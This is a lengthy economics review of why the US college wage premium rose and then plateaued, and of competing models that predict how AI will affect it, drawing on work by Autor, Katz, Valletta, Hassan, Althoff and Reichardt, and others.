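They compare the four decades before 1979 with the period from 1979 to 2017. The premium went from shrinking by 0.22 log points a year to growing by 0.72, an acceleration of 0.94. Growth in relative supply slowed from 3.07 to 2.13, a drop of 0.94. This slowdown explains 0.58 points (0.94 divided by 1.62, the elasticity of substitution), or 62% of the acceleration. Faster growth in demand explains the other 38%. In slides for a 2025 talk, Katz put the split at about three-quarters supply and one-quarter demand.

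The plateau looks different in the same table. Between the last two periods, growth in the premium fell by 0.99 log points a year. Relative supply also grew more slowly, which by itself would have raised premium growth by 0.20 points. Slower demand growth must therefore account for a fall of 1.19 points, more than the entire slowdown. Autor and colleagues call the weakening of demand growth from the early 1990s "puzzling", since computers and robots were supposed to be transforming work at the time.

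So the disagreement about supply mostly concerns the years before 2000. The accounts also date the plateau differently. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, finds that the premium kept rising until 2015 and has been flat since. Katz's series includes people with graduate degrees, whose pay pulled ahead in the 2000s. Bengali and colleagues leave them out of their premium. Katz also updates an earlier version of the model and finds that it overpredicts the premium in the 2020s, especially after the pandemic.

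### Whether demand is now falling

Azar and colleagues apply this kind of accounting to the drop since 2022. In the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, they conclude that relative demand for college labour has shrunk, the first sustained decline in a series going back to 1914. Demand growth is positive in every period in the table above.

How large a break depends on σ and on which wage series is right. Growth in D equals growth in relative supply plus σ times growth in the premium. Suppose that relative supply kept growing by 1.96 log points a year after 2022, as it did from 1999 to 2017. Relative demand would then have changed as follows, again in log points per year:

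| Fall in the premium, 2022–2026 | σ = 1.62 | σ = 2.5 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 log points (Azar and colleagues) | −0.1 | −1.2 | −5.7 |
| 2.6 log points (official medians) | +0.9 | +0.3 | −1.9 |

With the elasticity that Autor and colleagues use, even the larger fall in the premium implies only that demand stopped growing. Demand falls steeply only if the elasticity is high. With the official medians, demand is still growing in two of the three cases. In all six cases, demand grew more slowly than it did between 1999 and 2017, when the same calculation gives at least 2.3 log points a year.

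The 1940s also complicate the claim that the recent change is the first of its kind. The premium collapsed in that decade, but the averages for 1939 to 1959 hide the collapse. In one version of their regression, Autor and colleagues add a one-off adjustment of −13.6 log points for 1949. The demand trend in that version adds only 10.6 log points over ten years, so if the adjustment counted as demand, demand would have fallen slightly during the 1940s. They instead attribute the collapse to strong unions, tight labour markets and government pressure on wages, and similar explanations could apply to the years since 2022.

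### What counts as demand

The main weakness of the method is that it measures demand as a residual, the change in the premium that remains after subtracting the estimated effect of supply. The residual therefore includes anything else that alters relative pay, whether or not it has to do with technology.

Vogel (2025), for example, adds the minimum wage to the standard model in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage* and finds that its effect on wages starts small and grows substantially over three years. Vogel writes in the published abstract that minimum wages "play a role" in the college premium, which is more cautious than the 2023 working paper, where they had a central role. According to Katz's slides, the slowdown in demand since the 1990s is smaller when the model includes the minimum wage. Autor and colleagues suspect that union wage gains and minimum-wage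 increases lowered the premium in the late 1970s by more than supply can explain.

In the official median wage data, the premium has fallen since 2022 mostly because high-school graduates' pay rose. If that rise came from a shortage of workers in low-paid jobs, it would still appear in the equation as weaker relative demand for college graduates. Katz's slides list four possible reasons for the gap between the model and the data since the pandemic, each with a question mark: remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation. The equation cannot distinguish among them, so Azar and colleagues have to use a different method, comparing wages across occupations, to connect the fall with AI.

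The residual also includes the effect of changes in who graduates. The Cleveland Fed notes that technology may have continued to favour graduates while their average skills declined relative to other workers', with the two changes cancelling out. The calculation also multiplies errors in the wage data by σ. If σ is 6, an error of 1 log point in the premium becomes an error of 6 log points in demand, so the top-coding problem matters even more here than it does for the premium.

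Estimating σ from the data still requires an assumption about how demand would have moved, usually along a smooth trend, and the estimate changes with that assumption. Bengali and colleagues get an implied elasticity of about 7 when they fit a straight demand trend to the data from 1961 to 2023, and 2.4 when they let the trend curve.

Francis (2026), in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, broadens this criticism. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy published the original model in 1992, using data for 1963 to 1987. When Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney tested it on later years, it predicted a much faster rise in the premium than actually occurred, so they allowed the demand trend to change slope in 1992. Francis extended the revised model back to 1914 and found that its predictions were wrong there too. Claudia Goldin and Katz had meanwhile fitted the longer series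 by adding more changes in slope and a special adjustment for 1949. Francis argues that these additions account for most of the model's explanatory power and have little theoretical basis. Two series that both trend upwards can also appear related when they are not, and Francis reports that standard statistical tests suggest the model has this problem.

The criticism is hard to dismiss as far as prediction goes, because a model that needs a new trend every time new data arrive cannot predict the premium. It also applies to Bengali and colleagues, whose model fits the plateau partly because they chose its curved trend and drifting elasticity to do so. But in each of the repeated failures since 1987, the premium grew less than past demand and actual supply implied, so something other than the number of graduates was holding it down long before generative AI.

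### How supply responds

If a lower premium discourages people from going to college, graduates eventually become scarcer and their relative pay recovers. The usual precedent is the 1970s, when baby boomers were graduating in large numbers, the premium was falling, and the economist Richard Freeman published *The Overeducated American*. Growth in the relative supply of graduates dwindled in the 1980s as the youngest boomers finished college, and the premium climbed rapidly, according to Advisor Perspectives' *College Graduates Are Down But Not Out in the Job Market* (2026).

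The figures from Autor and colleagues support that account. The relative supply of college workers grew by 3.51 log points a year from 1959 to 1979 and by 2.28 over the next twenty years. With an elasticity of substitution between college and non-college workers of 1.62, the slowdown in supply explains about two-thirds of the acceleration in the premium's growth, and faster growth in demand explains the rest.

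It is less clear that students were reacting to low pay. Average schooling rose by nearly 0.8 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951, then barely changed for those born up to 1966. Many of the later group decided whether to go to college while the premium was falling, which fits the theory. But Katz also describes them as the cohorts that came after the Vietnam War draft. College students could postpone military service, so the end of the draft removed a reason to enrol. The generation after the baby boom was also smaller, which slowed the flow of new graduates regardless of what its members decided about college.

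Later experience suggests that schooling responds slowly, if at all, to pay. The premium doubled between 1980 and 2000, yet schooling grew by only 0.27 years per decade across the cohorts born from 1951 to 1993. After 2000, the relative supply of female graduates grew faster even though the premium flattened and college became more expensive.

Demand for graduates is also growing weakly now, unlike in the 1970s. From 1959 to 1979 it grew by 3.63 log points a year, fast enough that a slowdown in supply raised the premium. If relative supply stopped growing now, instead of rising by about 2 log points a year, the premium would gain 1.2 log points a year with σ at 1.62 but only 0.3 with σ at 6. Making up the 5.1 log points that Azar and colleagues report would take about four years in the first case and fifteen in the second, even if demand did not weaken further.

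A change in enrolment since ChatGPT's release could hardly have affected the supply of graduates by 2026. The first students to apply after November 2022 mostly started college in autumn 2023, and those who take four years will graduate in 2027. People who decide against college join the high-school-educated workforce straight away, but at 18 or 19 they are too young to be counted in premiums calculated for workers aged 25 and over. Katz's schooling series ends with people born in 1993, most of whom had chosen whether to go to college a decade before ChatGPT. These data therefore cannot show whether students are now turning away from college because of AI.

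Students can switch majors faster than the number of graduates can change, and someone already enrolled in 2022 could have switched before finishing. The supply-and-demand equation would miss this response because it treats graduates in all subjects as the same kind of labour. A student who moves from computer science to nursing leaves the relative supply of graduates unchanged, and if the move leads to better pay, the gain appears in the equation as an increase in demand.

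## Studies of why employers' demand for graduates slowed

Bengali and colleagues attribute the plateau in the premium mainly to slower skill-biased technological change, but their measure of demand is a residual, so it does not show why demand slowed. Other economists have proposed causes that all predate generative AI, but they disagree about whether technology, workers' skills or labour-market institutions did most to stop the premium from growing.

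### The automation of middle-skill jobs

Polarization is the loss of jobs in the middle of the pay scale while employment grows at the top and the bottom. Computers took over routine work and made analytical work more productive, but they had little effect on low-paid service jobs. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2011) presents a model of this process in which machines or workers abroad can replace moderately skilled employees.

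Valletta divides occupations into four groups to track the change. Routine jobs, both clerical and manual, fell from nearly 60% of US employment in the early 1980s to about 45% in 2015. Nonroutine cognitive jobs, mostly professional and managerial, rose from about 30% to just over 40%, and nonroutine manual jobs rose from 12% to 15%.

Polarization by itself should raise the premium, because people without degrees hold most routine jobs. It can hold the premium down only by hurting graduates who do routine work. In 2015, about 36% of people with only a bachelor's degree worked outside nonroutine cognitive jobs, up from 32% in 2000. Among people with graduate degrees, the figure was about 10%. If polarization works this way, people with graduate degrees should pull ahead of those with only a bachelor's, as they did between 2000 and 2010. But it doesn't easily explain why that lead stopped growing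 over the next five years, when nearly everyone with a graduate degree was doing the kind of work that computers should have made more valuable.

### A peak in demand for cognitive work

*The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (Beaudry, Green and Sand, 2016) argues that demand for cognitive work began to fall around 2000, when the technology boom of the 1990s ended.

In Beaudry and colleagues' model, firms employ skilled workers to build up "organizational capital", the knowledge of how to run a business with a new technology. Once firms have built up this stock of knowledge, they only have to maintain it. Suppose a firm has 100 units of it and loses 10% a year, so it needs 10 units of cognitive work a year to replace the loss. If computers make it worth having 150 units, and the firm adds a net 10 a year, it needs 20 units of work in the first year and 24 in the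 fifth. After that it only has to replace what it loses, which takes 15 units a year. Demand for skilled work drops by more than a third, even though the firm uses the technology as much as ever.

Graduates who can no longer find such work take less demanding jobs, and the people they displace move further down or leave the labour force, a process Valletta calls skill downgrading. Beaudry and colleagues support this account by showing that after 2000 employment growth slowed in the best-paid occupations relative to others, and that graduates shifted out of jobs heavy in cognitive tasks. Valletta adds that US productivity growth surged between 1995 and 2004 and then fell sharply, as one would expect if a technology boom had ended.

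The theory explains weak pay growth in general better than it explains a flat premium. If graduates take jobs from less educated workers, both groups lose, and the gap between them could widen or narrow. Valletta writes that Beaudry and colleagues note that their model has limited implications for relative wages.

"Reversal" is also a strong word for what happened to graduates' jobs. Valletta's figures imply that graduates in nonroutine cognitive work rose from about 23% of all employed people aged 25 to 64 in 2000 to about 29% in 2015. Some of that increase may have come from graduates replacing people without degrees in the same jobs. The number of graduates in cognitive work still grew, but more slowly than the total number of graduates.

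### Valletta's test of the two theories

Both theories predict that more graduates will end up in routine jobs, so that fact alone cannot distinguish between them. Valletta split the premium into two components. He estimated the premium separately in each of the four occupation groups and averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of total employment. This average, the "within" component, measures how much more graduates earn than less educated people in broadly similar work. The remainder, the "between" component, reflects the concentration of graduates in better-paid kinds of work.

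Valletta interprets a fall in the within component as a sign of skill downgrading, because it suggests that graduates have less of an advantage over others competing for the same jobs. A fall in the between component is consistent with either theory. The results are in log points.

| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's only over high school, within | 13.5 | 23.7 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
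| Bachelor's only over high school, between | 13.5 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Graduate degree over bachelor's only, within | 6.8 | 8.7 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 14.4 |
| Graduate degree over bachelor's only, between | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

For people with only a bachelor's degree, the between-occupation component fell by about 2 log points after 2000, offsetting part of the continued rise within occupations. For people with graduate degrees, the within-occupation component fell by about 2 log points after 2010. Valletta concludes that both polarization and skill downgrading contributed to the plateau, and that downgrading may have become more important at the top.

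How much the move into routine jobs matters depends on the starting decade. Growth in the bachelor's-only premium slowed by about 2.5 log points between the 1990s and the 2000s, and roughly four-fifths of that slowdown was between occupations. Measured from the 1980s, growth slowed by almost 11 log points, and about three-fifths of the slowdown was within occupations.

The evidence for downgrading is weaker than Valletta's conclusion suggests. Among people with only a bachelor's degree, the within component was still rising in 2015, although downgrading should have been lowering it. Among people with graduate degrees, the evidence depends on a small change in nonroutine cognitive jobs, where nine in ten of them work. Their pay advantage there over people with only a bachelor's fell by 1.6 log points between 2010 and 2015, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the fall could be chance.

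A change in who earns degrees could also explain the table without either theory. The share of employed workers with only a bachelor's degree rose from 20.5% in 2000 to 24.7% in 2015. If many of the additional graduates would have done routine work anyway, the between component would fall without any change in what employers wanted. Valletta found that almost all of the premium, and almost all of its change, arises within industries, so the decline of particular industries is a less likely cause.

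### The ageing of technology

In the theories above, something about computers favoured graduates and then stopped. *New Technologies and the College Premium* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2025) needs no such change, because it rests on the idea that graduates' head start with a new technology fades over time. The paper is an earlier version of *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, which rests on the same idea.

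The premium then depends on the mix of old and new technologies in use. If inventions arrive at a steady rate, whether fast or slow, both the mix and the premium eventually stabilize. A burst of invention raises the share of new technologies, and with it the premium, until those technologies grow old.

To measure this, Hassan and colleagues searched US patents filed between 1950 and 2016 for two-word phrases that were not in common use before 1930. They kept phrases that appeared in at least 100 patents and led to a technology entry on Wikipedia, leaving 5,949 technologies. They dated each technology to the first year in which at least 100 patents mentioned it and the number then doubled within five years.

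They then looked for the same phrases in 300 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. Few advertisements state whether the job requires a degree, so they gave each one the share of graduates in its occupation, 98% for a judge and 45% for a paralegal. By this measure, 56% of the jobs that involve a brand-new technology are college jobs, compared with 35% for a technology that is 80 years old. The fitted equation is

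ln(college jobs / other jobs) = 1.19 − 0.011 × age in years − 1.4 × ln(wage ratio)

If wages stay the same, demand for graduates relative to other workers falls by about 1.1% for each year that a technology ages. Hassan and colleagues also find this decline when they follow individual technologies over time, so it is not only because older technologies were simpler from the start.

*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 25 to 30 new technologies emerged each year before 1970. The number peaked near 250 in the late 1980s and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. The effect on jobs comes much later, because a technology's share of employment peaks 35 years after it emerges.

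Hassan and colleagues took several of the simulation's values from elsewhere, including an elasticity of substitution of 1.4 between graduates and other workers. They set the starting premium at 40 log points, its level before 1980, and used the measured pace of invention from 1970 to 2007. They held the supply of graduates fixed and did not tune the model to match the premium's rise after 1980. In the simulation, the premium rises by 27 log points between 1980 and 2010, compared with 28 in the data, and then levels off.

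The match is less impressive than it looks because the supply of graduates grew. By the paper's own estimate, that growth would have lowered the premium by 80 log points. Demand therefore had to raise it by about 105 points, and the pace of invention accounts for only 25 of them, roughly a quarter. The rest is again unexplained. The simulated plateau has the same weakness, since the simulation assumes no growth in the supply of graduates. It also begins after 2010, a decade later than the plateau in the bachelor's-only premium.

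Geography offers a further test, because new technologies reach dense cities first, so the premium should rise there before it rises elsewhere. The 2025 version of the model closely matches the gap in the premium between the densest and least dense places in 1990. It predicts that the gap would narrow to 13 log points by 2010, but the gap actually widened to 32. The revised model does better over a period that ends in 2005, explaining 6.2 of the 8.7 log points by which the premium grew more in cities than elsewhere, NBER reports. Still, the mechanism seems to work best for the years when the premium was rising.

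Some of the dates also look wrong. A list of each year's leading technology gives USB mass storage, a standard from the 1990s, for 1950, presumably because the phrase "mass storage" is much older than the technology in the Wikipedia entry it was matched to. Errors like this would tend to blur the link between age and skill, and the burst of invention also appears when Hassan and colleagues leave out the Wikipedia step.

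David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller found a similar life cycle in different data, according to NBER's summary. They compared people whose job titles were new to the Census Bureau's list with others in the same occupation, industry and county. Titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 log points more, and titles from the 1970s paid slightly less. But using earnings records, Leonid Kogan of MIT and co-authors found that new technologies also slow earnings growth for the highest-paid workers, apparently by making some of their skills obsolete.

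### Changes in workers' skills

The Cleveland Fed notes that measured demand for graduates can also weaken because their skills decline relative to other workers'. Valletta mentions one possible cause, the rapid growth since 2000 of for-profit colleges, whose graduates seem to gain little in pay.

*The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, by Raquel Fonseca and colleagues, estimates the skills of both groups and comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In the model, a wage is the amount of skill a worker supplies multiplied by the price of that kind of skill. Workers start their careers with some skill and divide their time between producing and training. Over a decade they lose about 10% of what they had and gain

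learning ability × (share of time spent training × current skill)^0.75

In the model Fonseca and colleagues use, starting skill and learning ability can differ between generations. Workers with the same level of education face the same price of skill in a given year, so differences in the height and steepness of each generation's wage path reveal differences in skill. They fit the model to census data on men working full time from 1940 to 2020, counting anyone with some college education as a college worker.

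They find that the price of college skill relative to other skill has hardly changed since 1940, but the amounts of skill that college workers and other workers have did diverge. Generations that entered work after the 1960s started with less skill and learned more slowly, and learning ability fell more among people who never went to college. In the fitted model, college workers earned 93% more than others in 2020. If starting skill and learning ability had stayed at their 1970 levels, the premium would have been 59%.

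By contrast, holding skill-biased technology at its 1970 level leaves the 2020 premium at 97%. This surprising result arises because less educated workers in the model gain from working alongside more productive graduates, so without the new technology they would have trained less and fallen further behind.

On this account, changes in skill kept the premium higher after 1970 than it would otherwise have been, so they cannot explain why it stopped growing. The estimates deserve caution, however, because the model has 102 unknown values and only 105 data targets, and 48 of those targets belong to generations whose wage histories Fonseca and colleagues had to complete by extrapolation.

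They also assume that everyone in a generation with the same education starts out alike, which makes it hard to tell worse preparation from a change in who goes to college. If ten people have abilities from 1 to 10 and the top three go to college, average ability is 9 among graduates and 4 among the rest. If the top six go, the averages are 7.5 and 2.5. Both averages fall, though nobody's ability has changed, and the gap between them is still 5. With a different spread of abilities, the gap could have widened or narrowed.

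### Unions and minimum wages

Unions and minimum wages can raise the pay of people without degrees, so the premium tends to shrink when they are strong and grow when they weaken. A one-off weakening could produce both the rise and the plateau, because the premium would climb while unions lost members and inflation eroded the minimum wage, then level off once most of the loss had happened. In the standard supply-and-demand equation, this would look like fast growth in demand for graduates followed by a slowdown. Katz's finding that the slowdown is smaller when the model includes the minimum wage is consistent with this explanation.

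Equitable Growth, a research and grantmaking organization that argues for stronger unions and higher minimum wages, considers these institutions a leading explanation. It cites Matthias Doepke and Ruben Gaetani, who compared the United States with Germany, where the premium has risen less since 1980. In their model, German job protection keeps workers with the same employer for longer, which makes it worthwhile to train people without degrees.

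Equitable Growth also cites Autor, Goldin and Katz, who found that wage inequality grew at about the same rate from 2000 to 2017 as from 1980 to 2000. The college premium accounted for 75% of the increase in the earlier period but only 38% in the later one. This is good evidence that something besides the premium was widening pay gaps after 2000, but it does little to explain why the premium levelled off. Equitable Growth also goes further than Autor and colleagues when it claims that a skills gap is a relatively unimportant cause of the premium. They find that supply and demand explain most of the premium's movements until the 2000s.

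This explanation is weakest in accounting for the earnings lead of people with graduate degrees over those with only a bachelor's, which grew until 2010. Few people in either group earn close to the minimum wage, so its decline can hardly have widened the gap.

### Which explanations fit together

Polarization and skill downgrading are partly compatible. Beaudry and colleagues start from polarization, and both processes would push people with only a bachelor's degree into routine jobs. But under polarization, demand for the most skilled work should have kept growing after 2000, while under downgrading it should have weakened. The graduate-degree premium grew until 2010, which fits polarization better, and then stopped growing, which is easier to reconcile with downgrading.

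The downgrading and ageing-technology explanations both attribute the premium's rise to the temporary effects of a technology boom. Under downgrading, when the boom ends, graduates take lower-level jobs and displace less educated workers. Under the ageing-technology explanation, less educated workers move up into jobs that used to require a degree, and their pay should start to catch up with graduates' pay. Valletta's averages show no sign of this between 2010 and 2015, when real hourly pay rose by only about 1% both for high-school graduates and for people with only a bachelor's degree. High-school graduates have gained ground since 2022, but a shortage of workers in low-paid jobs could also explain that.

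The sharpest disagreement is between Hassan and colleagues and Fonseca and colleagues, over why the premium grew. In Hassan and colleagues' model, a burst of invention made graduates' labour more valuable, which raised the premium by 25 log points or more. Fonseca and colleagues find that the relative price of graduates' skill barely changed, and that the premium grew because other workers fell behind in skill. The studies define college workers differently, and one covers only men, but those differences seem too small to explain the disagreement.

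Institutions could have mattered alongside any of these causes. They could explain some of the three-quarters of the demand shift that the technology-ageing model leaves unexplained. They could also account for some of what Fonseca and colleagues measure as lost skill. Their model represents institutions only through a term that changes everyone's pay in the same proportion, whereas a lower minimum wage mostly hurts people without degrees. If a generation earned less because the minimum wage had fallen, their estimates could therefore show it as less skilled.

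## What economic models predict AI will do to the premium

Economists have also begun to model the effects of AI, and some predict that it will lower the premium while others predict that it will raise it. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what AI supplies. If it gives everyone some of what graduates learned at college, the premium falls. If it does the simpler parts of a graduate's job and leaves the expert work, or needs an expert to direct it, the premium can rise.

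### AI as a source of codified knowledge

In the model that Levy Yeyati and colleagues propose, a worker's output depends on codified knowledge and on practical knowledge. Codified knowledge comes partly from the worker's schooling, E, and partly from AI, M(A), where A is the capability of AI in that occupation. The two add up to a single pool, Z:

Z = E + M(A)

Output depends on Z and on T, the practical knowledge gained from experience. Adding E and M(A) means that a fact from a chatbot is as useful as the same fact from a lecture.

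Suppose a college graduate and a high-school graduate have the same occupation and experience, but the college graduate has 15 units of codified knowledge and the high-school graduate has 10. If pay is proportional to the square root of codified knowledge, the college graduate earns 22% more. If AI then gives each of them 5 more units, the gap shrinks to 15%. Both workers now produce more, so a lower return to schooling does not mean that graduates are worse off.

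More generally, the return to a year of schooling in this model is

λ × θ × h

where λ is the percentage by which a year of schooling raises E, θ is the percentage by which output rises when Z rises by 1%, and h is E/Z, the worker's own share of the pool. AI always lowers h. If codified and practical knowledge are complements, so that each is worth more when the other is plentiful, AI also lowers θ and the return falls further. If they are substitutes, θ rises, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues show that it never rises enough to offset the fall in h.

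This result depends on the assumption that M(A) is the same for every worker in an occupation. But college graduates might get more out of AI, for example by asking better questions or catching more of its mistakes. If AI gave the college graduate in the example 7.5 units and the high-school graduate 5, the pay gap would not change, and a larger difference would widen it.

The model also does not determine whether AI raises or lowers average pay in exposed occupations. Graduates hold most of those jobs, so a general rise in pay there could increase the overall premium even if the return to schooling within each occupation fell.

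The prediction about experience holds only if codified and practical knowledge are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Once everyone can look up the rules, a caseworker's sense of which clients need closer attention is worth more. People acquire this judgment fastest at the start of their careers, so early experience gains the most value. But AI also makes some old routines obsolete, which reduces the value of experience.

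To see how the two effects combine, suppose AI increases the weight of practical knowledge in pay from 50% to 56%. If a year of work adds 10% to a beginner's practical knowledge, the value of that year rises from 5% of pay to 5.6%. For a veteran who learns only 2% more each year, it rises from 1% to 1.1%. If obsolescence then subtracts 0.3 percentage points from both, the beginner's year is worth 5.3% and the veteran's 0.8%. Pay therefore rises faster than before early in a career and more slowly later. Beginners would not necessarily earn more, because their starting pay could fall at the same time.

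### Easier tasks

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) separates three effects AI can have on a task. Augmentation makes every worker faster at it, automation has a machine do it, and simplification lowers the skill it requires.

When AI simplifies a task, it helps workers most if their skills fall far short of what the task requires. Using data on the skills, jobs and wages of Americans who were young in 1979, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that a worker one level short in a skill, on a scale from 1 to 7, is 4.3% less productive at the task. By their formula, the loss rises to about 16% for two levels and 33% for three. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, productivity rises by about 25% for a worker who was three levels short, by 4.5% for one who was one level short, and not at all for one who was already fully qualified.

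Althoff and Reichardt had language models rate nearly 20,000 work tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers a quarter of their time on average and can fully automate 22% of tasks, and when a skill requirement changes, it most often drops by one level.

In that scenario, the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%, compared with 13% with slow progress and 33% with rapid progress. Average wages rise by 28% in the moderate case, mostly through augmentation. Simplification slightly lowers average wages, because people learn less on the job when their tasks are easier. It also accounts for the whole fall in inequality, which would otherwise rise a little.

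In Althoff and Reichardt's model, verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills hold up best. Returns to majors in engineering, architecture, physics and mechanics therefore gain relative to other majors, and returns to law, political science, philosophy and sociology lose ground. An average premium for all graduates would not show these differences.

The 90–10 ratio measures overall wage inequality, not the college premium. The premium would probably fall too, since graduates are concentrated in the upper half of the wage distribution. The drop would probably be smaller, because much of the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is between people with the same education.

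Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts a fall in inequality even when it accounts for the slower adoption of AI among less educated workers. They represent this as a cost of adoption, which ranges from 28% of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly to 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. With these costs, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%, but the rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%.

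Job advertisements give some support to the idea that AI simplifies work. Since 2022, they have used less specialized vocabulary in the occupations that the model predicts AI will simplify most. The ratings of AI's future abilities, which came from language models released in 2024 and 2025, are less certain. Althoff and Reichardt checked these ratings against experts' ratings and experiments, but those checks cannot show whether the projections for later years are right.

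### Lower barriers to entry

Making tasks easier also lets more people enter an occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, give each occupation a minimum level of expertise and count how many more workers would qualify if AI lowered that minimum.

The number of people who become able to do a job can differ widely between occupations that look equally exposed to AI. AI could automate about 30% of the tasks in both university teaching assistants' and aerospace engineers' jobs. For teaching assistants, those tasks include relatively expert ones, such as grading and preparing course material. Once AI does them, the share of the workforce able to do the rest of the job rises by almost 30 percentage points. For aerospace engineers, the tasks are mostly documentation and record-keeping, and hardly anyone new qualifies once they are automated.

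Lower barriers alone would reduce inequality between occupations. The variance of log wages, a standard measure of inequality, would fall from 0.201 to 0.187. But AI also saves the most time in expert occupations, and this productivity gain alone would raise the variance to 0.253. Together, the two effects raise it to 0.230, so inequality increases. Workers at the very top gain most clearly, because few others are close enough to the most demanding jobs to enter them even when the requirements fall.

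Althoff and Reichardt reach the opposite conclusion about inequality from a similar mechanism. Part of the reason is the value each model gives to an elasticity, here called s, which measures how readily buyers switch between the products of different occupations. (It is a different elasticity from the one between graduates and other workers.) Hosseini and Lichtinger's approximation for the change in an occupation's wage is

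[(s − 1) × productivity gain − entrants as a share of the workforce] / (s + e)

where e measures how strongly higher pay attracts workers. Take an occupation in which AI raises productivity by 17%, new entrants equal 10% of the workforce, and e is 1. If s is 5, the value that Hosseini and Lichtinger use, the wage rises by almost 10%. If s is 1.57, as in Althoff and Reichardt's model, the wage hardly changes. When buyers switch readily, cheaper legal advice, for instance, brings in so much new business that lawyers' pay rises despite the competition.

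The lower elasticity has better support as a measure of substitution between occupations. Althoff and Reichardt take the midpoint of two published estimates of it, 1.34 and 1.81, while Hosseini and Lichtinger call 5 a standard value and cite theoretical work that uses 4. Hosseini and Lichtinger's prediction of greater inequality is therefore less secure than their finding that lower barriers reduce it. The models also differ in their productivity gains, which are much larger in expert occupations in Hosseini and Lichtinger's ratings but spread fairly evenly in Althoff and Reichardt's model.

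Workers would also need time to retrain. In a second version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, which includes the cost of switching occupations, lower barriers alone reduce inequality by about 9% in the long run, and 80% of that reduction occurs within nine years.

### Movement between occupations

Workers can also leave occupations in which AI holds down pay. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, show how such moves spread the effects of AI across the labour market. In the simplest version of their model, when AI makes an occupation's output cheaper relative to others', its relative wage changes by

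(m − s) / (m + k − 1) × the change in relative cost

Here m measures how easily AI replaces workers within the occupation, s is again buyers' readiness to switch, and k measures how easily workers change occupations. If m is larger than s, cheaper AI lowers the relative wage. With m at 2.5, s at 1.34 and k at 3.6, a 10% fall in the cost of AI lowers the relative wage by about 2.3%. With m at 0.9 instead, the same fall in cost raises the relative wage by 1.3%. A larger k makes these changes smaller, because workers who leave the occupation spread part of the loss to other occupations.

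Nobody has yet measured m for language models, so Carpena and Galle assume a range from 0.9 to 3, based on studies of earlier machines. They place each occupation within that range according to how much people use the AI model Claude to take over the occupation's tasks or to help with them. To estimate AI's effect on productivity, they start from an experiment in which consultants worked 25% faster with AI, then adjust that gain for each occupation's exposure.

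In Carpena and Galle's model, AI raises incomes by 9.3% for people who did not finish high school, 9.0% for high-school graduates, 8.6% for college graduates and slightly less for people with postgraduate degrees. They conclude that AI "modestly compresses the returns to education". People without degrees gain more because they are more likely to work in services, transport and repair, where AI replaces little labour and pay rises fastest.

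The compression is very small. If graduates' incomes rose by 8.6% and non-graduates' by 9.0%, a 75% income premium would fall to about 74.4%, a drop of 0.4 log points. Only about half of that drop comes from hourly pay, and the rest comes from hours and employment. By comparison, Azar and colleagues report that the wage premium fell by 5.1 log points between 2022 and 2026.

The consultants in the experiment used GPT-4, which newer AI models have far surpassed, so the effect today could be larger. But even a tenfold increase in the effect on hourly pay would not explain the whole fall. In the model, AI also affects everyone in an occupation equally, whatever their education, which leaves out the mechanism that Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe. If both mechanisms operate, their effects on the premium would add up.

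### Higher returns to expertise

Automation can also make the workers who remain in an occupation more valuable. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical occupations that computers changed over the past 40 years. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment rose 175%.

*Expertise* (2025) predicts that automation raises wages and reduces the number of qualified workers when it leaves an occupation's harder tasks to people, and does the opposite when it leaves the easier ones. Accounting software, for example, took over filing and basic arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the complex tracking and pricing, which left counting and stocking. Many more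 people could do those tasks, and their competition held wages down.

Autor and Thompson find the same pattern in 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%.

The premium should therefore rise if AI takes over the simpler parts of graduates' jobs, or the harder parts of jobs that people without degrees hold, as computers did for inventory clerks. AI can also raise pay for some workers in a profession and lower it for others. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to free senior engineers for design and raise their pay. For junior engineers, writing basic code is the expert part of the job, so the same tools should lower their pay, though more people may enter the field. In medicine, AI that diagnoses illness could lower doctors' pay and raise that of nurse practitioners, if regulators let nurse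 practitioners do more.

Higher pay in an occupation does not necessarily raise the college premium by the same amount. Some of the rise in accounting clerks' wages came from less expert clerks leaving. If AI pushed less expert graduates out of professional jobs in the same way, wage surveys would still include those who found other work as graduates. Their lower pay would offset part of the gain, though the premium would exclude graduates who found no work.

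Althoff and Reichardt's model includes this effect but predicts that it will be small for AI. In the model, automation changes relative wages much only if the automated tasks are unusually hard or easy for the occupation, and in their ratings the difference is rarely large enough to matter. Autor and Thompson's historical estimates suggest that the effect was considerable for computers. Whether it will be for AI depends on which tasks firms hand over, which can't be determined from ratings of what AI could do.

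AI could also raise the premium through learning. In the technology-ageing model of Hassan and colleagues, the premium would rise for a time if AI sped up invention. Without another such acceleration, the model predicts that the premium will fall halfway back to its long-run level by 2080.

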